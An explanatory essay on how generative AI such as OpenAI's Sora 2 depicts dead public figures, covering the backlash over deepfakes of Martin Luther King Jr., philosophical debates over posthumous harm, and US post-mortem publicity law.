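# How generative AI should treat dead public figures and the historical record

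## What does generative AI do with the dead?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video after training on very large collections of existing material. People use it, among much else, to put dead politicians and entertainers into new videos, to hold conversations with imitations of them, and to touch up or make up pictures of past events. That raises a question about the dead and their families, and a second one about evidence. What anyone knows of the past rests on the *historical record*, the surviving documents, photographs, recordings and testimony, and generative AI can now turn out convincing imitations of most of it. Public figures bring the two questions together, because they leave behind both relatives and a place in history. (Bereaved families also commission chatbots of their own parents or spouses, but those concern few people outside the family.)

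### Sora 2, from launch to closure

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released the video model Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, along with a phone app for making and sharing clips. The model turned a sentence or two of text into about ten seconds of realistic video with speech and sound. It could produce *digital replicas*, which are computer-generated voices or likenesses realistic enough for viewers to mistake them for real recordings of a particular person. OpenAI's main protection against unwanted replicas was to require consent. Users who wanted to appear in clips recorded their face and voice to create a "cameo" and chose who else could use it. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) commits the company to blocking depictions of public figures who have not signed up this way. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's risks and safeguards, applies the same rule to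 real people generally.

Neither document mentions the dead. Slashdot's *Sora's Controls Don't Block All Deepfakes or Copyright Infringements* quotes OpenAI's reply when PCMag asked about clips of dead celebrities: "we do allow the generation of historical figures". So strangers needed a living actor's consent to put her in a video, but anyone could depict a dead one. Depicting the dead was the *default*, meaning what an AI system does when neither the user's context nor the law settles the matter.

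Users of OpenAI's Sora have made fake videos of dead celebrities. Nusca (2025), in *Sora videos of deceased celebrities spark backlash*, lists the rapper Tupac Shakur living on in Cuba and the naturalist Steve Irwin stabbing the stingray that killed him. The clips of Martin Luther King Jr. were nastier. NPR's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’* describes fake footage of him stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from police. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* relays Washington Post reporting on two more, one in which he makes monkey noises during the "I Have a Dream" speech and one in which he wrestles Malcolm X. In OpenAI's own tests, which used prompts written to defeat the safeguards, its filters caught about 97% of extremist or hateful output. Either the filters missed the King clips or they did not count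 them as hateful. The published results have no category for depictions of dead people.

The families objected within days. Zelda Williams, whose father, the actor Robin Williams, died in 2014, asked people on Instagram to stop sending her AI videos of him and wrote that "it's NOT what he'd want". Bernice King replied on X that she felt the same about her father. Kelly Carlin-McCall, daughter of the comedian George Carlin, was getting emails about such videos every day, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025). Malcolm X's daughter, Ilyasah Shabazz, asked why AI developers were not showing the care they would want for their own families.

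OpenAI made its first concession on 8 October, when it told journalists that representatives or owners of the *estate* of a "recently deceased" public figure could ask it to keep the person's likeness out of Sora. (An estate is the heirs, executors or companies that hold a dead person's rights.) OpenAI did not tell Axios what "recently" meant. The word mattered because Williams had been dead for eleven years and King for fifty-seven, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips* notes. Sora was by then already blocking clips of Michael Jackson, who died in 2009.

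On 16 October, OpenAI and Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate announced in a joint statement that the company had paused depictions of King at the estate's request while it strengthened its "guardrails for historical figures". They acknowledged "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but held that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness, and that estates could ask OpenAI not to use it. Graves (2025) quotes most of the statement in *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures* and worries about the precedent, since a president with leverage over an AI company could press for the same treatment. King's daughter Bernice wrote that many of the clips "never rose to the level of free speech".

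This is an *opt-out* arrangement, in which anyone may depict a person until the rights holder objects. Under an *opt-in*, which living people had on Sora, nobody may do so until the rights holder agrees. According to NPR, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced an opt-in for rights holders days after the launch, but the joint statement only let estates ask that a person not be depicted. In *Forgiveness Before Permission*, Rosenberg objects that this leaves families to search the internet for misuse.

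The new rule was also vague. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, could not establish how OpenAI would distinguish a public figure from a historical one, or whether each family would have to apply separately. The block applied only to new videos, and UATL's *In the age of AI, MLK Jr. has a disturbing new life* (2025) found old King clips still circulating on social media the following week. King's estate also had better access to OpenAI than most estates. The charity Operation HOPE has said that its AI ethics council, which Altman co-chairs, acted as an intermediary between the estate and the company. In December users were still sharing videos of other dead public figures, and The Star's *AI resurrections of dead celebrities amuse and rankle* (2025) describes Saddam Hussein strutting into a wrestling ring and Pope John Paul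 II attempting to skateboard.

The cost of computing ended the episode. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set the closing dates as 26 April for the app and website and 24 September for the programming interface through which other developers' software could call the model. The company told Axios, in *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, that Sora's research team would continue to focus on "world simulation" research to advance robotics. CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch* reported that the company also spoke of trade-offs on products that use a lot of computing power. Sora had been losing roughly a million dollars a day, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, and its daily users had fallen to less than half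 of an early peak of around a million.

None of the reasons OpenAI gave for closing Sora had to do with the dead. The closure didn't take the capability away either, since the DeepLearning.AI article ranks Sora's best version nineteenth among video models, well behind rivals from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google. Later in 2026 OpenAI was planning to bring Sora back, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*. The trouble seems to have been avoidable. *Video generation with Sora*, OpenAI's guide for developers who used the programming interface, prohibits videos of real people, with no exception for historical figures, so the company was willing, at least on paper, to offer the same model under a stricter rule.

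### Five kinds of output

Besides producing videos like the Sora clips, generative AI speaks as the dead, alters genuine records, invents new ones, and makes factual claims about the past. These uses overlap, and each can mislead in a different way.

A digital replica misleads when viewers mistake it for a recording and believe the person said or did what it shows. The most outlandish clips are probably not the most dangerous, because few people will conclude that Queen Elizabeth II gushed over cheese puffs, another scene in The Star. A clip of King running from police could mislead more easily because it looks like something a bystander might have filmed and fits a stereotype that some viewers already hold. OpenAI tried to prevent such mistakes by putting a visible watermark on the videos, though Android Authority pointed out that users could easily crop it out. The company also attached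 data about the videos' *provenance*. In an archive, provenance means the documented origin and custody of a record; for a digital file, it can also mean attached data about how someone made it.

A *persona chatbot* is a language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, instructed to reply as a particular person. A teacher might set one up as Abraham Lincoln. If pupils ask about the Union, it can draw on a great deal that Lincoln wrote. If they ask about nuclear weapons, it will usually answer just as fluently and in the same voice, with no sign that it has gone beyond Lincoln's documented opinions. Although pupils know they aren't talking to Lincoln, they may come away believing that he held a view for which there is no evidence, or that he would have put it in those words.

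Altering a genuine record is subtler, since part of the result is real and a viewer who recognises that part has a reason to trust the rest. Deep Nostalgia, an app from the genealogy company MyHeritage, animates old photographs so that the sitter blinks and tilts their head. Users uploaded more than 8 million images in less than a week, according to an article from the American Historical Association, and Lincoln was among the people they animated. His face in such a clip comes from a real photograph, but the movements cannot be his, because nobody ever filmed him. Archivists call a record *authentic* when it is what it is presented as and nobody has tampered with it, and an animated portrait fails that test if it circulates as old film. Video models can also alter real footage. The first Sora, from 2024, could extend an existing video or fill in missing frames, according to OpenAI's *Sora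 System Card*.

An invented record has no original. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a fake television address in which Richard Nixon tells the nation that the Apollo 11 astronauts will not be coming home. Scientific American's *A Nixon Deepfake, a 'Moon Disaster' Speech and an Information Ecosystem* describes how a company converted an actor's performance into Nixon's voice. The film, which the team made as a warning, is also a digital replica, but the broadcast it shows never took place. It is a good warning because the words are genuine. A White House speechwriter drafted them in 1969 in case the landing failed, so a suspicious viewer who checks will find a real document that seems to confirm the fake. An invented photograph of a massacre or a crowd can also mislead people, even if it shows no one famous.

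The last kind is probably the most common, and it involves no imitation. Someone asks a chatbot a question about history, and it answers. If a student asks where Winston Churchill said a well-known line, the chatbot may name the right speech, or it may give a plausible speech and date for words he never said. There is no picture to inspect, and the answer reads like an encyclopedia entry, so the mistake can be copied into an essay or a web page and look like common knowledge to the next person who searches for it.

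### Why the model needs no footage

A convincing video of an event does not have to start from a recording of it. A camera captures light from a scene, so the picture exists because the scene did, but a video model has no such connection to what it depicts.

The system card says that OpenAI trained Sora 2 on diverse material, including publicly available internet data and material from partners, users and trainers. Sora 2 uses a technique called diffusion. In general terms, developers add random noise to a real clip until it looks like television static, then train the model to recover the clip, usually with a written description as a guide. After a vast number of these exercises, the model can start from static alone and remove the noise step by step to produce a clip that fits a new description.

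Training leaves the model with a large set of numbers that capture regularities, such as how King's face looks from different angles, how a supermarket aisle recedes, how a man moves when he runs, and how security camera footage differs from a newsreel. When asked for King fleeing a grocery store, the model combines these regularities rather than looking up a recording of the event. Each element is familiar from real pictures and only the combination is new, so the result can look right in every detail but show something that never happened. Language models produce false quotations in much the same way, by continuing a text with words that typically follow.

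A realistic depiction of an event is not evidence that it took place. Famous dead people are also easier to imitate, because a model's training data will contain far more pictures of King than of his neighbours.

### Three interests

Zelda Williams asked people to stop "doing this to him and to me", and those few words contain two of the interests at stake.

The first belongs to the dead, if they can have interests, which philosophers dispute. It covers reputation and dignity, and perhaps a say over the words that others attribute to them. Some countries recognise it in law through a *personality right*, which protects a person's dignity and identity and may partly outlast death.

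Survivors have their own interests. They grieve, and strangers send them videos of the dead. They may also have money at stake, because in many places heirs hold a *post-mortem publicity right*, which lets them control the use of a dead person's name, voice or likeness, mainly in commerce. Bernice King appealed to such laws in October 2025, and NPR noted that California's protection lasts 70 years. Survivors' wishes can differ from those of the dead, since an heir may sell a performance that the dead person would have refused to give.

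The third interest belongs to everyone who relies on the historical record, including historians, courts and anyone who learned about King from a film clip. Convincing fakes can enter *collective memory*, the picture of the past that a group shares and passes on. They can also do damage without fooling anyone, through the *liar's dividend*, the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake once convincing fakes are common. OpenAI's rule of October 2025 did not account for this interest. An estate could ask the company to stop videos that mocked King or Williams, but if it left flattering ones alone, the rule gave nobody else a way to object, however badly those videos misrepresented what had happened.

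## Can a dead person be wronged?

Zelda Williams objected to what strangers were doing "to him" as well as to her, so she assumed that her father could still be wronged. Philosophers have disagreed about that since antiquity. If the dead have nothing at stake, a digital replica can wrong only the living, and one that pleases the family and fools nobody wrongs no one. If the dead do have something at stake, a replica may wrong them even if the family approves.

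In an invented case, a senator named Marian Holt campaigned against the death penalty for thirty years and died in 2012. A week before her state votes on bringing back executions, a clip spreads online that looks like phone footage from her hospital room. In it Holt, thin and short of breath, says that she was wrong and that executions save lives. She never said or believed this, and someone made the clip by typing a description into a video model.

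To harm someone is, roughly, to make their life go worse, while to wrong someone is to treat them in a way they have a claim against. Hauskeller (2017), in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead*, points out that a thief can wrong a man while doing him good. Many people who doubt that anyone can harm the dead still feel sure that breaking a deathbed promise wrongs the person who died.

### The Epicurean argument

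Epicurus, a Greek philosopher writing around 300 BCE, argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist it has not come, and once it has come we no longer exist. Heathwood (2026), in *Posthumous Harm*, carries the reasoning over to events after death. Applied to Holt, it runs like this:

1. Something can be bad for a person only at a time when that person exists.
2. Holt stopped existing when she died.
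3. So when the clip appeared, there was no Holt for it to be bad for.
4. While she was alive, there was no clip.
5. So at no time was the clip bad for her.

The Epicurean argument assumes that there is no afterlife. Its opening premise means only that no one can be badly off at a time when they don't exist. The cause of a harm can still come before its victim, as when a company dumps toxic waste beside a house and harms a child born there two years later.

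The philosopher Thomas Nagel described a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back, and who never finds out. Many people think this is a misfortune for him, which means they accept that people can be harmed by things they never learn about. On that view, Holt's ignorance of the clip doesn't rule out its harming her. But the betrayed man exists and Holt does not, so someone can accept that he is harmed and deny that she is. Hedonists, who think that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse, reach the Epicurean conclusion that the dead can't be harmed more directly, since the dead feel neither.

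### Harm to the woman who lived

In 1984 the American philosophers George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg each argued that the victim is the living Holt, who certainly existed. Pitcher, as Hauskeller explains, counts an event as harmful to someone when it goes against one of their more important desires or interests. Many of those desires concern the time after death. Holt wanted people to remember her as someone who never gave way, and she wanted executions to stay abolished. The clip defeats the first desire if voters believe it, and the second if it swings the vote.

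Earlier, in the 1970s, Feinberg had suggested that a person's interests outlive her and that the harm is done to those interests. He gave up this view because it treated each interest as if it were "a little person in its own right".

If the victim is the living Holt, Feinberg holds that she was harmed from the moment she acquired the interest. A clip made decades later would then have harmed her in the 1980s, when she took up her cause, which sounds like an effect coming before its cause. Defenders reply that later events often settle what was true earlier without causing anything in the past. Heathwood imagines a smoker, Mia, who announces that today's cigarette is her last. If she smokes again in five years, today's cigarette was not her last, but smoking again doesn't alter that cigarette. In the same way, the clip makes it true that Holt, all those years, had a desire that was going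 to fail.

Hauskeller disagrees, arguing that if it was already true in the 1980s that someone would fake Holt's recantation, then the fake was bound to happen, and the future is not fixed like that. Heathwood replies that a defender can say Holt's desire counted as defeated only once the clip appeared, which requires neither a fixed future nor backward causation. Joan Callahan objected that the maker of the clip would be to blame decades before making it, but we can date the harm early and the blame late. The charge of backward causation therefore looks weak. Hauskeller's other complaint is harder to answer. Holt's life would get worse when the clip spread, better when a newspaper exposed it, and worse again if people forgot the correction. Such changes could continue for centuries, so no life would ever be complete.

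Desires that people no longer have are a harder problem for the theory. Richard Brandt imagined his six-year-old son deciding to spend his fiftieth birthday on a roller coaster. If the son has lost interest by the time he is fifty, skipping the ride doesn't seem bad for him. The dead have lost all their desires, so the same seems to apply to them. One reply is that the boy changed his mind, whereas Holt died with her desires unchanged. Heathwood answers that we would ignore the boy's old wish even if he had lost it through a blow to the head. Another reply is that skipping the ride does harm him, but the harm falls in his childhood, and past harms give nobody a reason to act now. The harm to Holt is also in the past, however, so this reply implies that it gives nobody a reason to act either. Some philosophers think past harms matter more than this, especially when they don't involve pain,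 but then they have to say that the boy's abandoned wish still counts for something.

Whether a dead person can be wronged depends largely on what makes a life go well. In *The vulnerability of the dead*, Geoffrey Scarre (2013) compares two deaths. Priam, king of Troy, dies content while the Greek fleet is still at sea, and the Greeks then destroy everything he built. A painter named Vin Gough dies miserable and convinced of his failure, and later becomes famous. Most of us think that the fall of Troy was bad for Priam, but few think that fame did Vin Gough much good. Scarre argues that Priam's story draws our attention to his achievements and the painter's to his experience, and that both are part of well-being. Holt is more like Priam, though the clip would not have harmed her if she had cared only about the comforts of office.

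David Boonin defends posthumous harm at book length in *Dead Wrong* (2019), and a review titled *David Boonin* (Timmerman 2022) summarizes his argument. In Boonin's example, Carol secretly cheats on Bob, who never learns of it and whose experience never changes. If Carol harms Bob anyway, something other than his experience must explain why. Boonin argues that the best explanation is that she frustrates a desire of his that is relevant to his own life. People also have such desires about what happens after they die. The painter Clyfford Still spent most of his career trying to ensure that a single museum would hold his work or that nobody would see it, and he got his wish about thirty years after his death. Boonin concludes that frustrating such a desire after someone has died can harm that person, which gives others a moral reason not to do it. He also notes that Carol harms Bob the instant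 she cheats, however far away he is, although no physical cause travels instantly. Frustrating a desire therefore doesn't harm someone the way a physical blow does, whether the person is alive or dead.

Timmerman thinks this comparison succeeds, but says it might instead lead a reader to doubt that frustrated desires harm anyone, including Bob. He expects the book to persuade mainly people who already share its starting point. That seems right. Someone who thinks Carol harms Bob by frustrating his desire can't easily deny that the clip harms Holt, but the comparison gives no reason to worry about Holt to someone who thinks Bob is unharmed.

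*Posthumous Repugnancy* (Kultgen, 2022) argues that if people can be harmed after death, many minor harms could turn an exceptionally good life into one not worth living. That may have seemed a remote possibility when insulting the dead took some effort, but a video model lets thousands of strangers each add a small insult in an afternoon. Yet it is hard to believe that enough of these insults could make Holt's life not worth living.

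### Interests she never had

Suppose a colleague of Holt's sincerely said he didn't care what anyone thought of him after his death, and someone makes the same sort of clip about him. On Feinberg's account, the clip defeats no interest of his and so does not harm him. In *Speaking of the Dead*, Scarre accepts this but thinks the slander may still wrong him, because telling damaging lies about a person fails to respect his standing as a moral agent, whether or not he minds.

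Nobody who died in 2012 had a view about today's video models. Some philosophers think that people can acquire interests after death. T. M. Wilkinson's example is an interest in having one's remains left undisturbed, which is new because a living person has no remains. Scarre replies that nobody exists after death to have the new interest, so it either belonged to the living person or is not an interest. The clip raises little difficulty here because Holt would not have wanted anyone to fake a confession from her, and it hardly matters whether they used a forged letter or a video model. A replica of Holt reading her own speeches to schoolchildren is less clear, because she might have loved or hated the idea and probably left nothing that settles which.

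A few philosophers avoid the problem by leaving desires out of the account. Barbara Baum Levenbook holds that being degraded is bad for a person whatever they want. She starts from the sexual abuse of a woman in a coma and argues that the abuse of a corpse likewise degrades the person whose corpse it is. On this view, the makers of the clips in which Martin Luther King Jr. makes monkey noises may have harmed him regardless of what he wanted. The hospital clip is a harder case because it is false and damaging but not obviously degrading. Levenbook's view also makes the timing problem worse. Defenders of a desire-based account can date the harm to when the person had the desire, but defenders of her view have no particular moment in the person's life to pick. Heathwood also questions, more generally, whether something can be bad for a person if nothing in that person would object to it.

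### If nobody is harmed

Ernest Partridge accepted the Epicurean conclusion. "Nothing happens to the dead," he wrote in 1981. Like Callahan, he did not think this meant that people may treat the dead as they please. Both explained our convictions about the dead by reference to the living. People want others to carry out their wills and keep promises to them after they die, and they can count on this only where the living do the same for those who have already died. Partridge's example was Alfred Nobel, who would have had little reason to endow his prizes if he had expected his survivors to spend the money on something they liked better.

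On this account the clip is wrong because of what it does to living people like Holt. Every campaigner who sees it learns that a stranger may reverse her life's work on video once she can't answer. Scarre grants that this is a reason to be careful, but only to soothe the anxieties of the living, not to care about the dead. The account also implies, oddly, that if the voters learned the clip was fake and living politicians were too thick-skinned to worry about their own turn, only the lie itself would be left to condemn.

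Survivors' feelings are easier to understand. Holt's widower may have to watch his wife, apparently dying, betray what she lived for. Such distress explains much of the anger over Sora, whether or not Robin Williams can be harmed. But it is a poor guide to what is owed to the person in the video. It no longer applies once everyone who cared about her has died, and it fails if her relatives are responsible. In the *Michigan Law Review*, Williams (2018) discusses an example from Herzog's book *Defaming the Dead*, in which siblings publish an obituary describing their mother as cruel and neglectful. If the description is false, they may have wronged her, but their own feelings can't explain why, since they would hardly be upset by what they published. Similarly, if Holt's children supported the death penalty and made the clip, an appeal to the family's feelings would count in favour of it.

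Immanuel Kant thought that anyone who slanders the dead wrongs them, and that anyone, not only a relative, may defend them. Scarre finds two concerns in Kant's remarks, that people should give praise and blame where they are due and that they should do justice to the dead person, who keeps a claim to the credit she earned. Kant thought that well-founded accusations against the dead were proper, so his view would allow a biographer to report real evidence that Holt had wavered. By his standard, the clip is wrong even if nobody believes it. But Kant admitted that he could not explain how the moral law extends beyond the end of a life.

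Hauskeller offers a partial explanation. He suggests that harming someone is like kicking them, which requires them to be there, while wronging someone is more like remembering them, which others can do a million years after the person's death. Heathwood's survey contains the objection that anyone who thinks a person must exist to be harmed may also think a person must exist to have their rights violated. The comparison with remembering shows that we can stand in some relations to people who no longer exist, but not that these relations involve obligations.

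The clip also deceives voters who have an important decision to make, and they are owed the truth about what a respected senator believed, whether or not Holt is owed anything. This objection is the least controversial, since even a strict Epicurean can accept it. It also applies to flattering fakes. A clip in which Holt comforts a condemned man she never met would have pleased her and her family, but it would still give the public a false picture of her. The objection no longer applies if the clip carries a label that viewers notice and understand, because then it deceives nobody. Anyone who still finds the labelled recantation wrong has to appeal to Holt herself, to her family or to the security of people like her.

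### De Baets on duties to past generations

The historian Antoon De Baets tries to explain what the living owe the dead without claiming that the dead can be harmed. *A Declaration of the Responsibilities of Present Generations Toward Past Generations* (De Baets, 2004) defines the dead as "former human beings". In his view, they are less than human beings, because they no longer have needs, interests or choices, but more than objects, because they still remind us of the people they were. They have no rights, since they have lost the autonomy on which rights depend. De Baets thinks it more accurate to say that the living have a duty to bury the dead decently than that the dead have a right to a decent burial.

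De Baets argues that the living can have duties to the dead even if the dead have no matching rights. He draws on the philosopher Alan White, who observed that moral and religious codes often impose duties without giving anyone a corresponding right. In his view, the dead have symbolic value and a dignity that the living should respect, and from this he derives a list of responsibilities. Four concern the body and property: the corpse, the funeral, the burial and the will. Three concern personality (identity, image and speech), and one concerns heritage. As a consequence, the living also have rights to memory and to history. De Baets drew up the list long before anyone could fake Holt's recantation, but the clip interferes with her identity, her image and her speech.

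An Epicurean might ask why symbolic value should create a duty for anyone. De Baets's reasoning will not convince someone who thinks every duty must protect somebody's interests, but it does describe how most people already behave. They bury strangers decently without first deciding whether the dead can be harmed.

Historians have stricter duties. *A New Human Rights-Based Theory of Historians' Responsibilities (in a Nutshell)* (De Baets, 2024) begins from international human rights law, which attaches special duties to freedom of expression. Historians must respect, protect and promote history. Respecting it means approaching the past honestly, and De Baets allows no exceptions. Protecting it means opposing abuses by others, which requires only reasonable effort, and that can be less where the state restricts historians' freedom. So a historian who made the Holt clip and passed it off as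 real would break an absolute rule. A historian who had studied Holt's papers and recognised the clip as a fake would have a duty to act, though how much she had to do would depend on her position. De Baets gives more weight to preventing abuses than to investigating or exposing them afterwards.

### Time and fame

Scarre argues that, leaving aside the pain to living people, a scandalous lie about Cleopatra is as wrong as one about Diana, Princess of Wales. If the victim is always the person who lived, these duties don't weaken with time, because Cleopatra's interests while she was alive were as real as Diana's.

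People differ in how far ahead their concerns reach. Priam might have minded less if the Greeks had destroyed Troy a century later, and Cleopatra probably never wondered what people in the twenty-first century would think of her. A few people want to be remembered forever. The poet Horace hoped for a monument more lasting than bronze, and Herostratos burned down the temple at Ephesus only to be remembered for it. A false story crediting someone else with the fire would harm Herostratos more than any insult. So on Scarre's account, a claim fades when the person's own concern runs out, not after a fixed number of years.

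The other grounds weaken differently with time. Grief lasts only as long as the people who knew the dead, though people can feel a weaker attachment to an ancestor or a hero. Partridge's argument from the security of the living probably weakens too, since most people worry more about the decade after their death than about the next millennium. The public's claim to the truth need not weaken at all. Peter Shaffer's play *Amadeus* (1979) portrayed Antonio Salieri as Mozart's jealous murderer about a century and a half after Salieri's death, and many people know nothing else about him. The Richard III Society, which was founded in 1924 and had more than four thousand members when Scarre wrote, still campaigns to clear the name of a king who died in 1485.

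Holt's choice of public life weakens her claim in one respect. Her votes, speeches and failings are the public's business, and her critics may quote them against her for as long as they like. A playwright may reasonably put her on stage, and a satirist may mock her. Scarre thinks people may want privacy for their medical history or friendships, but that privacy protects less of a senator's life than of a private person's. Still, the reason to scrutinise politicians is to learn what they really did and said, and the clip makes that harder. It also attacks what she stood for, which is a large part of any public life. A private person's opinion about the death penalty may be a small part of who they were, but Holt spent thirty years on hers and asked others to trust her because of it.

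### Consent given before death

If Holt had agreed in advance to a digital replica, the case on her behalf would seem much weaker. Recent work on AI and the dead treats consent as important but insufficient. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) argues that an acceptable replica should be based on the person's own intentions while alive, with clear disclosure, restricted purposes and someone to look after it. It also notes that permission to use old material does not cover new statements. For example, a woman may be happy for her family to read her diary but appalled if a model used it to write new opinions in her name.

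Spitale and Germani suggest limiting replicas to the person's recorded words, or letting families veto them. Neither safeguard fully protects the dead person. Holt must often have summarised her opponents' case before answering it, so an editor could make her appear to recant using only those sentences, and her family, as we have seen, might approve of the result.

A courtroom video from Arizona shows how hard it is to speak for a dead person, even with good intentions. Christopher Pelkey was shot dead in a road-rage incident in 2021, and his family played an AI-generated video of him addressing the court at the sentencing in 2025. According to O'Grady (2026), in *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living*, his sister Stacey Wales left out anything she wasn't sure he would have said, including that he forgave the man who shot him. Yet Spitale and Germani say the avatar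 addressed the shooter with forgiving words. Whichever account is right, people attributed to Pelkey an attitude that his sister had deliberately left out. In September 2026 an appeals court overturned the sentence, though not the conviction, because the trial judge had allowed the video and relied on it. Kathleen Coleman, a classicist at Harvard, raised a deeper worry about scripts of this kind, which is that "nobody is ever completely predictable."

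Consent can also become outdated. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *Beloved Afterlives* that asking whether the person once agreed "freezes authority at the moment of creation". Afterwards, the provider may switch to a new model, relatives may inherit control, and clips may travel far beyond their intended audience. The researchers examined the public documents of 93 services, most of them for preserving or simulating dead people or pets. For 82 of them, information about consent or authority was thin, as was information about how to object. Some services may have better controls than they publish, and the study relied on mostly English documents and one main coder. Shi and DiFranzo propose that authority should remain traceable as a replica changes hands, and that the people it affects should be able to ask for review or correction without each having a veto.

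Suppose Holt had lived long enough to license a replica to a museum, so that visitors could ask it about her career. She would have agreed to an imitation of the views she held. That agreement could not cover a change of mind, because she had not had one, and nobody can work out from thirty years of consistent speeches what would have persuaded her to abandon her views. She could have given a narrower permission, such as letting a satirist make her recant in a film. She would then have no complaint about the hospital clip if the satirist made it for that film. Voters who saw the clip outside the film would still have a complaint, and Holt could not have waived it for them.

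## Who controls a dead person's likeness in the United States?

The United States has no national post-mortem publicity right. About half the states have created one, by statute or through their courts, but their rules differ widely. The right lasts 20 years after death in Virginia, 50 in Texas and 100 in Indiana, while Wisconsin's statute covers only the living. If Marian Holt had signed a licence that let only one museum use her replica, whether her heirs could enforce it would depend first on which state she lived in when she died.

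Where the right exists, it is property that its owner can license or leave in a will. If there is no will, it usually passes to relatives. An heir who sues over a replica is suing because someone used her property without permission, so she doesn't have to show that the replica insulted the dead person. American families generally can't sue for libel over lies told about someone who has already died.

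### How the right came to outlast death

American courts first treated unwanted uses of a person's picture as invasions of privacy, and a privacy claim ends when the person dies. In 1953 a federal appeals court, in a dispute between two chewing-gum companies over photographs of baseball players, recognised a separate "right of publicity", an interest in the money a famous face can earn. Heirs can usually inherit things that earn money, but courts were slow to accept that heirs could inherit this right. In 1979 the California Supreme Court refused to let the heirs of Bela Lugosi, who played Dracula, control merchandise bearing his face. A year later a federal appeals court ruled that Elvis Presley's right had not survived him.

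Georgia reached the opposite conclusion in 1982, in a case about Martin Luther King Jr. American Heritage Products was advertising plastic busts of King for $29.95 and promised to set aside a small share of the price for the King Center in Atlanta, which had refused to endorse the busts. The center and King's estate sued, and the federal appeals court asked the Georgia Supreme Court what Georgia law was.

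The Georgia judges reasoned partly that a right ending at death is worth less even to the living, because a company will pay less for exclusive use of a celebrity's face if that exclusivity could end at any time with the celebrity's death. They also held that it did not matter that King had never sold his image, because someone who avoids commercial use of his image during his life deserves at least as much protection after death as someone who sold his. This second reason concerns what King wanted and has little to do with money, so it would count against a fake that earns nothing as much as against a $29.95 bust. But the court defined the wrong more narrowly, as using a person's name or likeness without consent for the user's own financial gain.

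One judge, Charles Weltner, agreed that the company should lose but objected to the new right. He thought it was ill-defined and put free speech at risk. In 1984, Tennessee and California passed statutes that let the right survive death.

### Marilyn Monroe's home

Monroe died in August 1962 at her house in Los Angeles, but she also kept an apartment in Manhattan. Her executor told the California authorities that her *domicile*, meaning her permanent legal home, was New York, which spared the estate California inheritance tax. For about forty years, her domicile mattered for little else.

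Marilyn Monroe left most of her estate to her acting teacher, Lee Strasberg, and his widow later controlled a company, Marilyn Monroe LLC, that licensed her image. In 2005 the company went to court against photographers' archives that were selling their own licences for famous pictures of Monroe. Federal judges ruled in 2007 that Monroe could not have left anyone a right that did not exist when she died. California's legislature responded within months by amending its statute to treat people who died before 1985 as having owned the right at death. The amendment could help the company only if Monroe had been a Californian, which the company now argued.

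The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the argument in *Milton H. Greene Archives v. Marilyn Monroe LLC* (2012). It relied on judicial estoppel, a rule that stops a party that has won by taking one position from taking the opposite position in a later case. Monroe's representatives had benefited from calling her a New Yorker for tax purposes in the 1960s, so the court held the company to that position. New York had no post-mortem publicity right at the time, so the company had no right to enforce.

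New York has since created such a right, which took effect in May 2021, according to the law firm MSK. It does not cover Monroe because it excludes people who died before it took effect. *New York's New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that this exclusion was an important part of the compromise that led the film studios' trade association to accept the law.

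### California, New York and Tennessee

These three states each began with a *merchandise clause*, which bars people from using the dead to sell things, and have since added or widened a *replica clause* aimed at digital imitations. Tennessee did so in the ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security), in force since July 2024. California did so in Assembly Bill 1836, which took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. New York did so in the New York State Senate's *S. 8391* (2025), which the governor signed on 11 December 2025, according to BillTrack50's *NY S08391*.

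| | California (Civil Code § 3344.1) | New York (Civil Rights Law § 50-f) | Tennessee (ELVIS Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | A "deceased personality", whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value at death or because of it | The same, but only if "domiciled in this state" at death and only for deaths since 29 May 2021. The replica clause covers only people who acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for a living | Any "individual", "living or dead", famous or not |
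| Term after death | 70 years | 40 years | 10 years, then until the heirs go two years without using the right commercially |
| Merchandise clause | Consent needed for use on goods or in advertising and selling | The same | The same, and also for fundraising |
| Replica clause | Consent needed to produce, distribute or make available a replica "in an expressive audiovisual work or sound recording" | Consent needed to use a performer's replica in an audiovisual work, a sound recording or a live musical performance, if the user knows it is an unauthorised replica | Consent needed to publish, perform, distribute or transmit a "voice or likeness", if the user knows it is unauthorised. Also covers tools made primarily for this purpose |
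| News | Exempt | Exempt, along with any "political campaign" | Exempt as far as the First Amendment protects it |
| Documentary and biography | Exempt, with "some degree of fictionalization", unless the use is meant to pass for an authentic recording and does | Exempt, with "some degree of fictionalization" | Showing the person as themselves is exempt as far as the First Amendment protects it, unless the work is meant to pass for an authentic recording and does |
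| Satire, parody, comment | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt as far as the First Amendment protects it |
| Remedies | Merchandise: the greater of $750 or actual damages, plus profits. Replicas: the greater of $10,000 or actual damages | The greater of $2,000 or compensatory damages, plus profits. Punitive damages possible | Actual damages plus profits, and court orders to stop |

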